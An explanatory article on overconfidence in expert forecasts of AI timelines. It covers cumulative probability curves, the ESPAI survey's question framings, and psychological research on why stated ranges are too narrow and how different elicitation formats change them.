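# Overconfidence in expert forecasts of AI timelines, and how the way of asking shapes the answers

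## What a forecast of an AI date states, and what overconfidence means

AI timeline forecasts are predictions of when artificial intelligence will reach some described ability, such as driving a truck, proving a publishable theorem or doing every job that people do. AI researchers, professional forecasters and bloggers all make them. The forecasts are judgements, because no law of nature determines the year in which a machine will reach a given ability. Forecasters weigh what they know and give either one date or several dates with a probability for each. These guesses are rough but may be unavoidable. Katja Grace, who leads the largest survey of such forecasts, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes the guesses down.

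Psychologists have long found in laboratory studies that when people give a range and say they are 90% sure it contains the right answer, the range often contains it less than half the time. If AI researchers are similarly overconfident, the dates they publish are far less certain than they look. This is hard to check, partly because most of the predicted dates are still in the future, and partly because the same person may give different dates when the question is asked in a different form.

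### A date as a curve

A milestone here means a described AI capability whose arrival date someone is forecasting. Suppose the milestone is a robot that can enter a kitchen it has never seen, clear the table and wash up as well as an average adult. In December 2026, a forecaster says the robot will arrive in 2036. A listener learns little from that date alone, because it doesn't show whether the forecaster would be astonished if the robot arrived in 2031 or in 2060.

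She thinks the robot is very unlikely to arrive next year, but the chance that it has arrived grows as the years pass. Suppose she puts that chance at 10% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2036 and 90% by the end of 2050. On a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side, a line through those three points is her cumulative curve, which statisticians call a cumulative distribution function. Its height at any year is the chance she gives that the robot has arrived by then. The line can never fall, because a robot that has arrived by 2036 has also arrived by 2037. It may level off below 100% if she thinks the robot might never arrive.

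Subtracting one probability on the curve from another gives an 80% interval. She gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2030, so her 80% interval runs from 2030 to 2050, with a 10% chance of arrival before it and 10% after it. The interval is lopsided because 40% of her probability falls in the six years from 2030 to 2036, while the next 40% is spread over the fourteen years from 2036 to 2050. Forecasts of AI dates often have this shape, since a milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late.

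Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions*, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The 50% interval therefore runs from 2027 to 2045. The writer leaves a one in four chance beyond 2045, partly to allow for being "fundamentally wrong about everything". Repeating the forecast as "2034" omits this stated uncertainty, which a test for overconfidence has to examine.

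### Three ways to ask for the same curve

People don't have a complete curve in mind, so a survey has to ask questions whose answers give points on it. Three types of question are common. The table shows each type as a question to the forecaster in the kitchen robot example.

| Type | What the asker fixes | Wording | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range question | The chance that one interval contains the date | "Between which two years are you 80% sure the robot will arrive?" | 2030 to 2050 |
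| Quantile question | One or more probabilities | "By what year is there a 10% chance? A 50% chance? A 90% chance?" | 2030, 2036, 2050 |
| Probability question | One or more years | "What is the chance by 2036? By 2046? By 2076?" | 50%, 84%, 99% |

All of these answers come from her curve, whose height at year t is F(t). A probability question gives t and asks for F(t). A quantile question gives the height and asks for the year. A range question asks for two years, a and b, with F(b) − F(a) = 0.8. More than one range meets this condition, since roughly 2029 to 2047 also holds 80% of her probability. The asker can narrow it to one range by requiring equal chances of falling before and after the range.

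A perfectly consistent forecaster would therefore give answers that fit the same curve whichever question came first. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) note in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports an early survey of machine learning researchers, that quantile and probability questions pick out different points on the curve but are otherwise logically equivalent. Their respondents nevertheless gave later dates when answering probability questions. Such a gap shows that something other than belief about AI affected the answers. It does not show which answer is closer to the truth, and a consistent forecaster could still be wrong.

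Three points also don't determine a whole curve. Many different curves pass through 10% in 2030, 50% in 2036 and 90% in 2050, and they differ widely after 2050, so the analyst has to choose one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) counts this fitting as one of two processing steps. The other is combining many people's curves into one, and both require the analyst's judgement.

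### The survey and its two largest milestones

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire that the research project AI Impacts sent to authors from leading AI publication venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the results of the latest round, which cover 1,580 researchers, did not come out until September 2026.

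To ask about dates, ESPAI uses quantile questions (its "fixed-probabilities" framing) and probability questions (its "fixed-years" framing). Each respondent gets the same framing throughout and gives three year-probability pairs for each milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists the fixed probabilities as 10%, 50% and 90%, and the fixed years as usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

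Most of the milestones are narrow, like folding laundry or assembling a LEGO set from its instructions. Two are as broad as a milestone can be:

- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** arrives when machines working without human help can do every task at a lower cost than people and to a higher standard.
- **Full automation of labour (FAOL)** arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, so that for any occupation someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

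In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the definitions of both HLMI and FAOL told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". A date for FAOL is therefore a date by which machines could do every job, and the forecast would still be right if employers took decades longer to use them. ESPAI defines feasibility more exactly for the narrow tasks, counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get it done in under a year. The HLMI question also assumes that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so a respondent who fears a great war in the 2030s is supposed to leave that risk out of their HLMI forecast.

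Respondents have put FAOL more than half a century later than HLMI in every round, even though the two look like nearly the same event. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation immediately or very soon after. The gap is a reason to be cautious about relying on a single published date.

### Calibration, hit rate and overprecision

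Suppose the kitchen robot arrives in 2055, outside the forecaster's 80% interval, which ended in 2050. She had given a 10% chance to dates after 2050, and events with a 10% chance do happen. A single outcome can make a forecast look bad without refuting it, unless the forecast gave that outcome almost no chance.

Checking a forecaster's probabilities takes many forecasts. She is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the milestones she gives a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date should arrive by then, and about nine in ten of those she gives a 90% chance. For intervals, the usual measure is the hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Her 80% intervals should have a hit rate near 80%, though luck can shift the rate considerably in a small sample. With ten unrelated questions, a forecaster whose 80%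 intervals are exactly the right width will still score six hits or fewer about 12% of the time.

When the hit rate falls well short of the stated figure over many questions, the most likely explanation is overprecision, which means giving intervals too narrow for one's accuracy. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues apply the idea to the whole distribution. People put too much probability near their favoured answer, relative to how accurate they are, which makes the cumulative curve climb too steeply.

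People usually call this overconfidence, but the word has other uses that have little to do with ranges. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorted the research by what each study measured. Close to two thirds of the experiments concerned overestimation, which is thinking one has done better than one has. A student who believes he got five answers right on a ten-question quiz, but got three, has overestimated. A small share concerned overplacement, or ranking oneself too high. For example, a student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. The remaining 31% concerned overprecision, or being too sure that one is right. In the paper's quiz example, a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five. If twenty of them scored above five, the group was too sure.

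The students in that last example may have been too sure that they had done *badly*. Overprecision can go in either direction, which is easy to forget in AI forecasting because "overconfident" tends to suggest someone who expects great things soon. A researcher who gives a 99% chance that no machine will wash the dishes before 2090 may be as overprecise as one who gives a 99% chance that a machine will do it by 2028.

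Overestimation and overplacement can move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. A survey finding that AI researchers think highly of their own foresight, or rate it above their colleagues', would therefore not establish whether their ranges are too narrow. From here on, overconfidence means overprecision.

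The format of a question can hide the difference. Many experiments asked people to choose between two answers (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?) and then say how sure they were. Moore and Healy point out that being too sure in this format is both overestimation of one's performance and overprecision, and that no analysis can separate the two. A single probability question about an AI date has a similar weakness. If someone gives the kitchen robot a 90% chance by 2030 and it doesn't appear by then, the curve may have been too steep, or its slope may have been sensible but its position several years too early.

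### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

A forecast centred too early or too late has a location error, whatever its width. This error is easily mistaken for overprecision, as two more invented forecasters show. Assume that the evidence available in 2026 supports the curve described above, with its centre at 2036 and its 80% interval from 2030 to 2050. Ines also puts her centre at 2036, but her 80% interval runs only from 2034 to 2039. Karl's interval is a reasonable twenty years wide, but he has misjudged the pace of robotics, so his centre is 2046 and his interval runs from 2040 to 2060. The robot arrives in 2032, outside both intervals.

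Both intervals missed on the same side. A reader can't tell from a record of two failed 80% intervals that Ines should have widened hers and Karl should have shifted his.

Even with hundreds of questions, a hit rate alone is not enough to tell whether a forecaster's intervals are too narrow or consistently too early or too late. Suppose her errors follow a normal distribution. If her 80% intervals are well centred but half their proper width, they will contain the answer about 48% of the time. If they have the proper width but are all shifted in one direction by half that width, they will contain it about 49% of the time. The direction of the misses helps distinguish the two problems. When intervals are only too narrow, some answers fall before them and others after, whereas when they are consistently too late, nearly all the missed answers fall before them.

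Still, the two faults are harder to separate than the examples of Ines and Karl suggest. A range should be wide enough to allow for the chance that the forecaster has misjudged its centre. If Karl's centres are ten years late on one milestone and ten years early on the next, his ranges should be wide enough to cover those errors, and if they are not, he is overprecise after all. An error is purely one of location only if it runs in the same direction across many milestones. Such an error is hard to identify in AI forecasts, because AI milestones tend to depend on the same underlying progress. One unexpected leap can bring a dozen of them forward together, so a dozen milestones that arrive earlier than forecast may reflect a single mistaken belief about the speed of progress.

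Widening every range doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that, historically, 80% of AI milestones had arrived between two and sixty years after somebody first described them. A forecaster who knew only this could answer "two to sixty years" to every question and, if the pattern held, be right 80% of the time, which is excellent calibration for 80% intervals. But the washing-up robot and HLMI would get the same range, and a company deciding whether to start building kitchen robots this year would learn nothing from it. A useful forecast is as narrow as the forecaster's knowledge permits, so a hit rate means little without the widths of the intervals. Even wider ranges, say from 2027 to 2500 on every question, would push the hit rate close to 100%. For intervals labelled 80%, that is also a calibration error, in the opposite direction from Ines's.

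## Why people's stated ranges are too narrow

### How often the answer falls outside

Most of the evidence comes from quizzes about quantities that the researcher can look up but the participant can't, such as the length of the Nile or the year of Mozart's birth. In the classic example, Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969), untrained people gave 25% and 75% quantiles, which together mark out a 50% interval. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) quotes the result in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*. Twice as many true answers fell outside the intervals as inside, so the hit rate was about 33% rather than 50%.

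In experiments where people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside them. Researchers most often ask for 90% intervals, which usually contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. People rarely give ranges that are too wide. Moore and Healy found that some ways of asking produce less overprecision than others, but none made people's ranges too wide.

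People's ranges are too narrow even when the questions are chosen at random. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, sampled their questions this way and found that 90% intervals contained fewer than 45% of the true answers. They found little general overconfidence with two-choice questions, where most of the overconfidence disappears once researchers draw the questions at random from a well-defined set. Other quizzes can make people with sensible general knowledge look overconfident by including many questions where a usually reliable clue is misleading. For example, someone asked whether Rome or New York lies further north will probably say New York, because its winters are colder, and will be wrong.

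### Erratic widths and narrow widths

A low hit rate doesn't by itself prove that people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Suppose someone's knowledge of Charles Darwin justifies an 80% interval of 1800 to 1840 for his year of birth, with her possible errors following a normal curve around 1820. She can't judge the right width exactly, so on one occasion she gives an interval 10 years too narrow, 1805 to 1835, and on another, one 10 years too wide, 1795 to 1845.

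The narrow interval has a 66% chance of containing the true year, and the wide one has an 89% chance. Being too narrow lowers her chance by 14 percentage points, while being too wide by the same amount raises it by only 9, because years further from the middle of the curve are less probable. Her intervals have the right width on average, but their average chance of containing the true year is 78%, not 80%. Random variation in width therefore lowers the hit rate even for a person who has no tendency to be too narrow.

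The loss in this example is tiny, and there is a limit to how large it can get. In the most extreme case, half of a person's 90% intervals shrink to a single point and almost never contain the answer, while the other half are twice the proper width and almost always contain it, which gives a hit rate of about 50%. Klayman and colleagues found a hit rate of under 45%, so variation that is as likely to widen a range as to narrow it cannot fully explain their result, at least if errors roughly follow a normal curve.

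To find out how much is left over, researchers need a measure that random variation in width doesn't distort. One such measure is the ratio of the error a person expects to the error she makes. On a normal curve, an 80% interval 40 years wide implies that she expects to miss by about 12 years on average. If her central guesses do miss by about 12 years over many such questions, the ratio is about 1. If they miss by 25 years, the ratio is about 0.5, and her ranges are about half as wide as they should be. Random variation in width cancels out because the expected error is proportional to the width. An interval that is 10 years too narrow lowers the expected error by about three years, and one that is 10 years too wide raises it by the same amount.

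Experiments that separate the two causes have found that erratic widths contribute, but that systematic narrowness is the main cause. In some cases people's ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been, given the accuracy of their knowledge. A 90% interval shrunk to 40% of its proper width would contain the answer about 49% of the time, in line with the hit rates above. *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2013) similarly found that students, professional traders and investment bankers were more overconfident than imperfect knowledge plus random error could explain. Some people were also consistently more overconfident than others, which random error alone would not produce.

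### Where the narrowness comes from

One explanation is anchoring. People start from a best guess, move outwards until the values begin to look implausible, and stop too soon. Gelman describes forming a range in roughly this way for the career passing yardage of the American footballer Tom Brady. He guessed 50,000 yards, with 20,000 and 100,000 as reasonable bounds, then widened the range on the assumption that he was as overconfident as Alpert and Raiffa's participants. On a normal curve, 33% of the probability lies within 0.43 standard deviations of the centre and 50% lies within 0.67, so a range with a 33% hit rate has to grow by a factor of about 1.56 to become a true 50% range. Gelman rounded this to 1.5, worked in ratios because yardage can't be negative, and got a range of 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure was 89,214, which was already within his original range.

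If anchoring is the cause, people who name a best guess first should give narrower ranges than people who start by thinking about the extremes. The number of similar cases they know should matter only by affecting how good their best guess is.

Another explanation is that people base their ranges on the few examples they remember. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, suppose that a person asked for the population of Burma remembers that it is in Asia and recalls the populations of, say, four other Asian countries. For a 50% interval, she drops the lowest and highest quarters of these figures and gives the range that remains, perhaps 25 to 60 million. She recalls the figures without bias, and her only mistake is to treat four countries as though they were the whole continent.

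That mistake is enough to make her ranges far too narrow. A small sample tends to be less spread out than the population it comes from. Hansson and colleagues calculate that with four remembered cases, this alone cuts the hit rate of a 50% interval to 39%. The sample is also likely to be centred in the wrong place, which lowers the hit rate further, to 34%.

The simplest case is a range that a person calls 100% certain. Suppose she is estimating a figure for Burma, remembers the figures for three other countries, and gives the smallest and largest of those as her limits. If all four countries are random picks from the same continent, Burma's figure is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth. It falls outside her range if it ranks first or fourth, so her "certain" range is right half the time. Hansson and colleagues also got 50% when they simulated the process with United Nations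 data for 188 countries.

The 34% predicted for four remembered cases is close to the 33% in Alpert and Raiffa's experiment. But nobody counted how many cases those participants recalled, and a different number would have changed the predicted hit rate, so the match is weaker support than it looks. The model also makes testable predictions. People who know more cases should give better ranges, and people who judge the probability of a range someone else set should be close to calibrated, because the share of a small sample that falls inside a fixed range is a roughly unbiased estimate of the true share. In an experiment with 40 students, Hansson and colleagues found that judging ranges led to much less overconfidence than producing them. The students who judged ranges were still overconfident by about 10 percentage points, though, while the model predicts almost no overconfidence. The researchers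 suggest that different people may recall many of the same countries, which would make their errors overlap.

Soll and colleagues found an error that doesn't depend on remembered cases. They distinguish variation in the world, such as differences in how far people in a city travel to work, from a person's ignorance of that variation. A well-calibrated distribution has to allow for both. In one of their experiments, 594 people spread probability over a set of categories for questions like the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in a given American city. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. Telling some participants the city's median made their answers more accurate, but their distributions were about as wide as everyone else's. The people who knew less had not spread their probability any further to compensate. The result also counts slightly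 against anchoring, since being given a centre did not narrow people's distributions, but only slightly, because the other participants had presumably supplied a centre of their own.

A later experiment with 960 people located the error more precisely. One group estimated what share of a population falls into the most common of five categories, whichever category that is. Their average answer was 42%, close to the true figure of 41%, so they had a good idea of how varied the world is. Another group picked the category they believed was most common and then estimated the chance that a random person belongs to it. That chance should be lower, because they might have picked the wrong category. Their average answer was 41%, but the true figure was 28%.

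These participants were aware of their ignorance. Those who said they were "not at all confident" of having picked the right category lowered their probabilities enough to be well calibrated. Those who felt very confident gave higher probabilities than the other group's estimates for the most common category. That can't be justified, because even certainty about the category would only make the two figures equal. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two sources of uncertainty when they should add them.

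If people make too little allowance for what they don't know, listing it should help. *Known Unknowns* (2015) reports experiments in which people listed things they didn't know before stating their confidence in answers to trivia questions. This reduced overconfidence substantially, and worked better than the traditional advice to consider why the other answer might be right. When Soll and colleagues instead asked people how confident they were about the category, the average estimates did not change. Perhaps naming particular gaps in one's knowledge has an effect that a general feeling of ignorance doesn't, although the two teams used different tasks.

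### Whether a narrow range is a mistake

People may also give narrow ranges because wide ones tell the listener little. Soll and colleagues attribute this idea to Yaniv and Foster, who described a trade-off between being accurate and being informative. A driver who says a journey will take "between 3 hours and 5 days" is almost certain to be right, but has told the passenger little that is useful. On this account, people asked for a 90% interval give a range that would be useful in conversation and pay little attention to the percentage.

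In at least one study, people's 99% intervals were no wider, within statistical error, than their 75% intervals. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which participants gave intervals with a stated confidence such as 90%, then estimated that the intervals would capture the true value far less often, for instance 50% of the time.

Some philosophers have used this evidence to defend participants in such experiments. Asking "what range does the population fall in?" invites an informative answer, and a narrower range is more informative because it rules out more possibilities. Asking for the probability that the population is above 60 million doesn't favor one answer in this way, because "50%" is as complete an answer as "95%". People with perfectly calibrated beliefs could therefore give ranges that look badly overconfident, because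 they misunderstood what the researcher wanted and answered as they would in everyday conversation.

Researchers can't easily use payments to get people to state ranges that reflect their real uncertainty. If a researcher pays for every interval that contains the answer, participants do best by answering "between zero and infinity". If the researcher instead pays for getting exactly nine out of ten right, participants can give nine absurdly wide intervals and one that is certainly wrong.

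The defence explains why ranges look worse than other kinds of answer, but it doesn't account for all of the overconfidence. Participants in the study by Soll and colleagues assigned probabilities to categories instead of choosing ranges, and they were still too sure, even though honest answers earned the highest expected bonus. The bonuses averaged only between about 50 and 90 cents, and the researchers acknowledge that larger ones might have had more effect. People also don't always ignore the percentage. Students in the experiment by Hansson and colleagues gave wider ranges at 75% than at 50%, and wider again at 100%, though each student answered at all three levels, which may have drawn their attention to the difference.

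The sizes of the errors suggest that both sides are partly right. Overconfidence of 10 to 13 percentage points, as in Soll and colleagues' experiments, is much smaller than the shortfall of 30 to 60 points that is usual for 90% intervals. The comparison is rough, because the questions and the measures differ. Still, much of the narrowness could come from the wish to be informative or from relying on small samples from memory, and a smaller part from real overconfidence. The cause matters less to someone who has to act on a forecast, because a "90%" range that contains the truth half the time will mislead a reader who takes the figure literally.

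### Ranges for something that has never happened

The quizzes also ask about single events, such as Mozart's birth, but a person who doesn't know the year can estimate it from when other classical composers lived. A forecaster asked about the kitchen robot has no earlier robots of that kind to go by, and high-level machine intelligence has nothing close to a precedent.

The memory account is therefore the hardest to apply to AI timelines. A forecaster might recall a few older milestones, such as the defeat of the world chess champion, or imagine a few ways the next decade might go. Either would be a small sample, and a range taken directly from it would probably be too narrow. But the calculation that produced 34% assumes that the remembered cases and the unknown one are random draws from the same group. Nobody knows what group HLMI belongs to, and three futures imagined by the same person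 are likely to share the same assumptions.

Anchoring requires only a first guess, and forecasters of AI timelines can take one from the many dates already published. The pressure to give an informative answer should be at least as strong as in a quiz, because people who ask an expert for a date want to plan around it, and "some time between 2028 and 2150" sounds like a refusal to answer. That pressure should be weaker in a survey that asks for one year at a time, because no single year is a vaguer answer than any other.

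The failure to allow for one's own ignorance seems the most likely to carry over to AI forecasts, because it doesn't depend on remembering past cases or wanting to please a listener. It could even be worse for AI dates than for commuting times. Soll and colleagues cite earlier findings that people are less overprecise when they forecast from a series of past values, such as stock prices, than when they answer general knowledge questions. They suggest that seeing the data makes people think about how much outcomes vary. A milestone that has never been reached has no past arrival dates to look at.

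None of this shows how much to widen a forecast range for an AI date. Gelman could multiply his range by 1.5 because Alpert and Raiffa had counted how often ranges like his were wrong. A similar correction for AI dates would require a count of how often the ranges in AI forecasts contained the right answer.

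## How the form of the question changes the width of the answer

A correction like Gelman's holds for only one way of asking a question. With the same knowledge, Alpert and Raiffa's participants would probably have needed a different correction factor if the researchers had asked the question differently. In a reply that Gelman added to his post, the psychologist Jon Baron doubted that any mathematical correction would work consistently, but thought that some psychological changes to the task might help a lot. Many of the changes researchers have tried alter the question.

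### One range or two bounds

In three experiments on interval estimates, Soll and Klayman (2004) compared an ordinary 80% range question with a version that splits the task into two separate questions. The participant first names a number low enough that there is a 90% chance the true answer is above it, then a number high enough that there is a 90% chance the true answer is below it. These numbers are her 10% and 90% quantiles, so they should enclose 80% of her probability, just as the single range should.

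In practice, about 39% of the true answers fell inside the single ranges, and about 57% fell between the separate bounds. On a normal curve, 39% of the probability lies within 0.51 standard deviations of the centre and 57% lies within 0.79. Splitting the question therefore captured about as many more true answers as making every single range 55% wider would have. To capture 80%, the ranges between the separate bounds would still have had to be about 60% wider.

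Soll and Klayman suggest that asking separately for the earliest and latest plausible dates makes people search their knowledge twice. Someone asked how early the typewriter could have been invented may think of the first steam-powered printing presses, then think of photographs of Edwardian offices when asked how late. If she is asked for a single range, she may use the same memories for both ends.

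The advantage doesn't always appear. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 residents of Pittsburgh to forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead. The single 90% ranges and the pairs of separate bounds each contained the actual temperature 74% of the time. The separate bounds were further apart on average (33°F versus 24°F), but much of the difference came from eight people who gave extremely low or high bounds. A few very wide intervals raise the average width but add hardly any hits. Each participant also answered in every format, so one answer may have influenced the next.

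### Adding a middle guess

A researcher can also ask for the median, the value that the person thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. When Soll and Klayman asked for a median as well as two bounds, the hit rate rose from 51% to 59%. If anchoring makes ranges narrow, asking for the median should have made them narrower still. The result is relevant to AI forecasts because ESPAI's quantile questions ask for the same three points, at 10%, 50% and 90%.

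However, all of the improvement came from questions about city temperatures. For questions about when things were invented, the hit rate was 42% with or without the median. Of the subjects in these experiments, invention years are the closest to AI dates, since both concern when a technology arrives. If the ranges were well centred and errors followed a normal curve, 80% ranges with a 42% hit rate would have to be about 2.3 times as wide to contain the answer 80% of the time, so a twenty-year range would become forty-six years.

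That multiplier may not apply to AI researchers, who know far more about their own field than most people know about the history of inventions. But the result makes it risky to assume that asking for a median will improve the ranges in a survey about dates. Perhaps the median question helps much only when people have a sense of what is typical, as they do for the weather in a large city.

Asking people to estimate the same quantity again doesn't necessarily help either. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports an experiment in which participants estimated each quantity twice, each time giving a range that they expected to contain the true value 90% of the time. For the second attempt, some were told to consider the opposite of what they had assumed, and others used a Fermi-style strategy of breaking the problem into smaller estimates. Average hit rates were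 between 30% and 34% on the first attempt and between 31% and 35% on the second. Most of the misses were overestimates, so the low hit rates were partly due to ranges being placed too high. The researchers point out that the scale had a lower limit but no upper one. The same is true of dates for future milestones, which can't be earlier than the present.

The percentage in the question also affects whether the range is too narrow or too wide. *The coherence and consistency of investors' probability judgments* (Budescu and Du, 2007) found that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. This is an exception to the usual finding that ranges are too narrow, whatever the format. The intervals were too similar in width across the three levels, so no single multiplier could have corrected them. A factor large enough to fix the 90% intervals would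 have made the 50% intervals even worse.

### Judging a range instead of producing one

In all of these formats the participant has to find the values. A researcher can instead supply the values and ask for a probability. *Format dependence in subjective probability calibration* (Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, 1999) examines how much this matters. Hansson and colleagues report that, in this line of research, people show almost no overconfidence when they choose between two answers and say how sure they are, a little when they give the probability of a statement (such as that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants), and a great deal when they produce ranges. Ranges that people call 100% certain often contain only about 40% of the true values.

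The comparison has a weakness because a statement about one threshold concerns only one end of a person's distribution, while a range involves both. Hansson and colleagues therefore showed judges ranges that other students had produced. A judge would read, for example, that the population of Burma lay between two given figures, then choose the probability that this was true, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

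When other people judge a set of ranges, the hit rate stays the same and only the probability attached to the ranges changes. Suppose 40% of the ranges contain the correct answer. If the people who produced them said they were 75% certain, they were overconfident by 35 percentage points. If the judges give the same ranges an average probability of 50%, the judges are overconfident by only 10 points.

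The students who had judged ranges then produced their own for the same countries, and their overconfidence rose to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of the students who had produced ranges from the start. They seemed to understand the limits of their knowledge fairly well when they judged ranges, but not when they produced them.

Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) report in *Subjective Probability Intervals* that judging the ranges almost eliminated overconfidence in two further experiments. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants doubted even their own ranges, so the judge needn't be a different person.

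Winman and colleagues turned this into a procedure for obtaining a range without asking anyone to produce one. The researcher sets a target probability, such as 80%, and asks the participant to assign a probability to an interval. The next interval is wider if her answer is below the target and narrower if it is above.

For example, the person forecasting the kitchen robot might give 40% to 2033–2040 and 70% to 2030–2045. The procedure stops when she gives 80% to 2030–2050. Ranges found this way were less overprecise than ranges people produced directly. But when people went back to an ordinary range question, their ranges were too narrow again.

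*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computerised tool that also avoids asking for a range directly. People make a series of choices, and the program builds a range from the values those choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments that compared it with eight direct methods, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses. Most other changes of format affect only the width of the range.

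### Letting people choose their own confidence

Researchers often use a three-point procedure, in which an expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and the researcher sets the confidence level that the two limits should represent. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a four-step version. The expert gives the same three values without a set confidence level, then says how confident she is that her interval contains the truth. This format takes advantage of the fact that people are more realistic when they judge a range than when they produce one.

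In two of the studies, 45 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease. In the other, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across all three studies, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found a hit rate of 68% for 80% intervals. The average overconfidence was 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). That is a good result by the standards of this research, although the experts were answering questions in their own fields, unlike participants in most quiz experiments.

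The evidence that the fourth step caused the improvement is weaker. In the two studies that compared the four-step and three-point procedures directly, the four-step version did better by 0.61 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18. The true benefit could therefore be almost nothing or very large.

The four-step question also creates a problem for the analyst. One expert may be 60% sure of her interval and another 95% sure of his, and their widths can't be compared until both intervals represent the same confidence. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, converted every interval to 80% by moving its limits towards or away from the best guess:

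- new lower limit = b − (b − l) × 80/m
- new upper limit = b + (u − b) × 80/m

Here b is the best guess, l and u are the limits the expert gave, and m is her stated confidence in per cent.

Suppose the kitchen robot forecaster gives 2032 and 2044 as limits and 2036 as her best guess, and is 60% sure of the interval. Rescaling it to 80% multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower limit moves from four years before the best guess to just over five, and the upper limit from eight years after it to nearly eleven, so the rescaled interval runs from about 2031 to 2047.

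This is narrower than the interval from 2030 to 2050 that she would give if asked for an 80% interval directly. The formula scales the interval's width in proportion to the stated confidence, but most distributions thin out away from the centre, so each extra percentage point of probability requires more added width than the last. On a normal curve, widening a 60% interval to 80% requires multiplying its width by 1.52. The formula multiplies it by only 1.33, which gives an interval containing 74% of the probability. If an expert was 95% sure, the formula shrinks the interval too little, and it still contains about 90%. The hit rate of rescaled "80%" intervals therefore depends partly on which confidence levels the experts chose.

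Hemming and colleagues used the formula because it was simple. They asked 76 people about coming events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. As a safeguard, they showed participants their rescaled intervals, told them they would be scored on these, and let them use a second round to change any that didn't match what they believed. Where rescaling gave an impossible value, such as a negative number of starfish, the researchers cut the interval off at the nearest possible value.

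The question doesn't define "best guess", which could mean the median, the most likely value or the average. It also doesn't ask how the remaining probability divides between values below and above the interval. For the kitchen robot, much more of it might lie on the late side. To draw a cumulative curve from four-step answers, an analyst has to ask further questions or make assumptions about both.

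### Spreading probability over bins

Another approach is to divide all the possible answers into bins and ask for the probability of each. Haran and colleagues call their version Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. In the Pittsburgh experiment, the bins were below 40°F, 40 to 49, 50 to 59 and so on, up to 110 or above, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%. To obtain a 90% interval, the researchers started with the bin the participant rated most probable and added neighbouring bins, then part of one more, until the total reached 90%.

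These intervals contained the true temperature 88% of the time, compared with 74% for each of the other two formats. In a second experiment, 116 people forecast the temperature in Washington, DC a month ahead. Their intervals contained the true temperature 74% of the time with bins, compared with 29% when people gave a range.

The weather affects these figures more than one would expect with 103 participants. All the actual temperatures in the Pittsburgh experiment were between 67°F and 73°F, so the participants were in effect answering almost the same question. The hit rate is the share of their ranges that happened to include about 70°F. In Washington, where the temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F, the same range question had a hit rate less than half as high. The difference between formats is more informative than either figure alone, because people in both formats faced much the same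 weather.

A third experiment is better evidence about forecasts of dates. Haran and colleagues asked 334 people when each of 16 American presidents of the twentieth century was first elected. Participants gave ordinary 90% ranges for half of the presidents and used ten bins, one for each decade, for the other half. The ordinary ranges contained the correct year 54% of the time, compared with 77% for the intervals from the bins. The intervals from the bins were 36 years wide on average, twice the width of the ordinary ranges. In all three experiments, the middles of the intervals from the bins were no closer to the truth than those of the ordinary ranges.

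Haran and colleagues thought the bins made people consider values they would otherwise have overlooked. In support of this, people who used the bins first gave wider ranges afterwards, averaging 21 years, against 16 for those who started with ranges. Hu and Simmons (2022) ran what they consider a cleaner test of this effect in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* and could not reproduce it.

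They also proposed a less flattering explanation for the wider intervals. Someone who sees eight or ten empty boxes may feel she should put something in most of them, even if she thinks some of the outcomes are impossible. The interval calculated from her answers would then be wider, even though she was no less certain.

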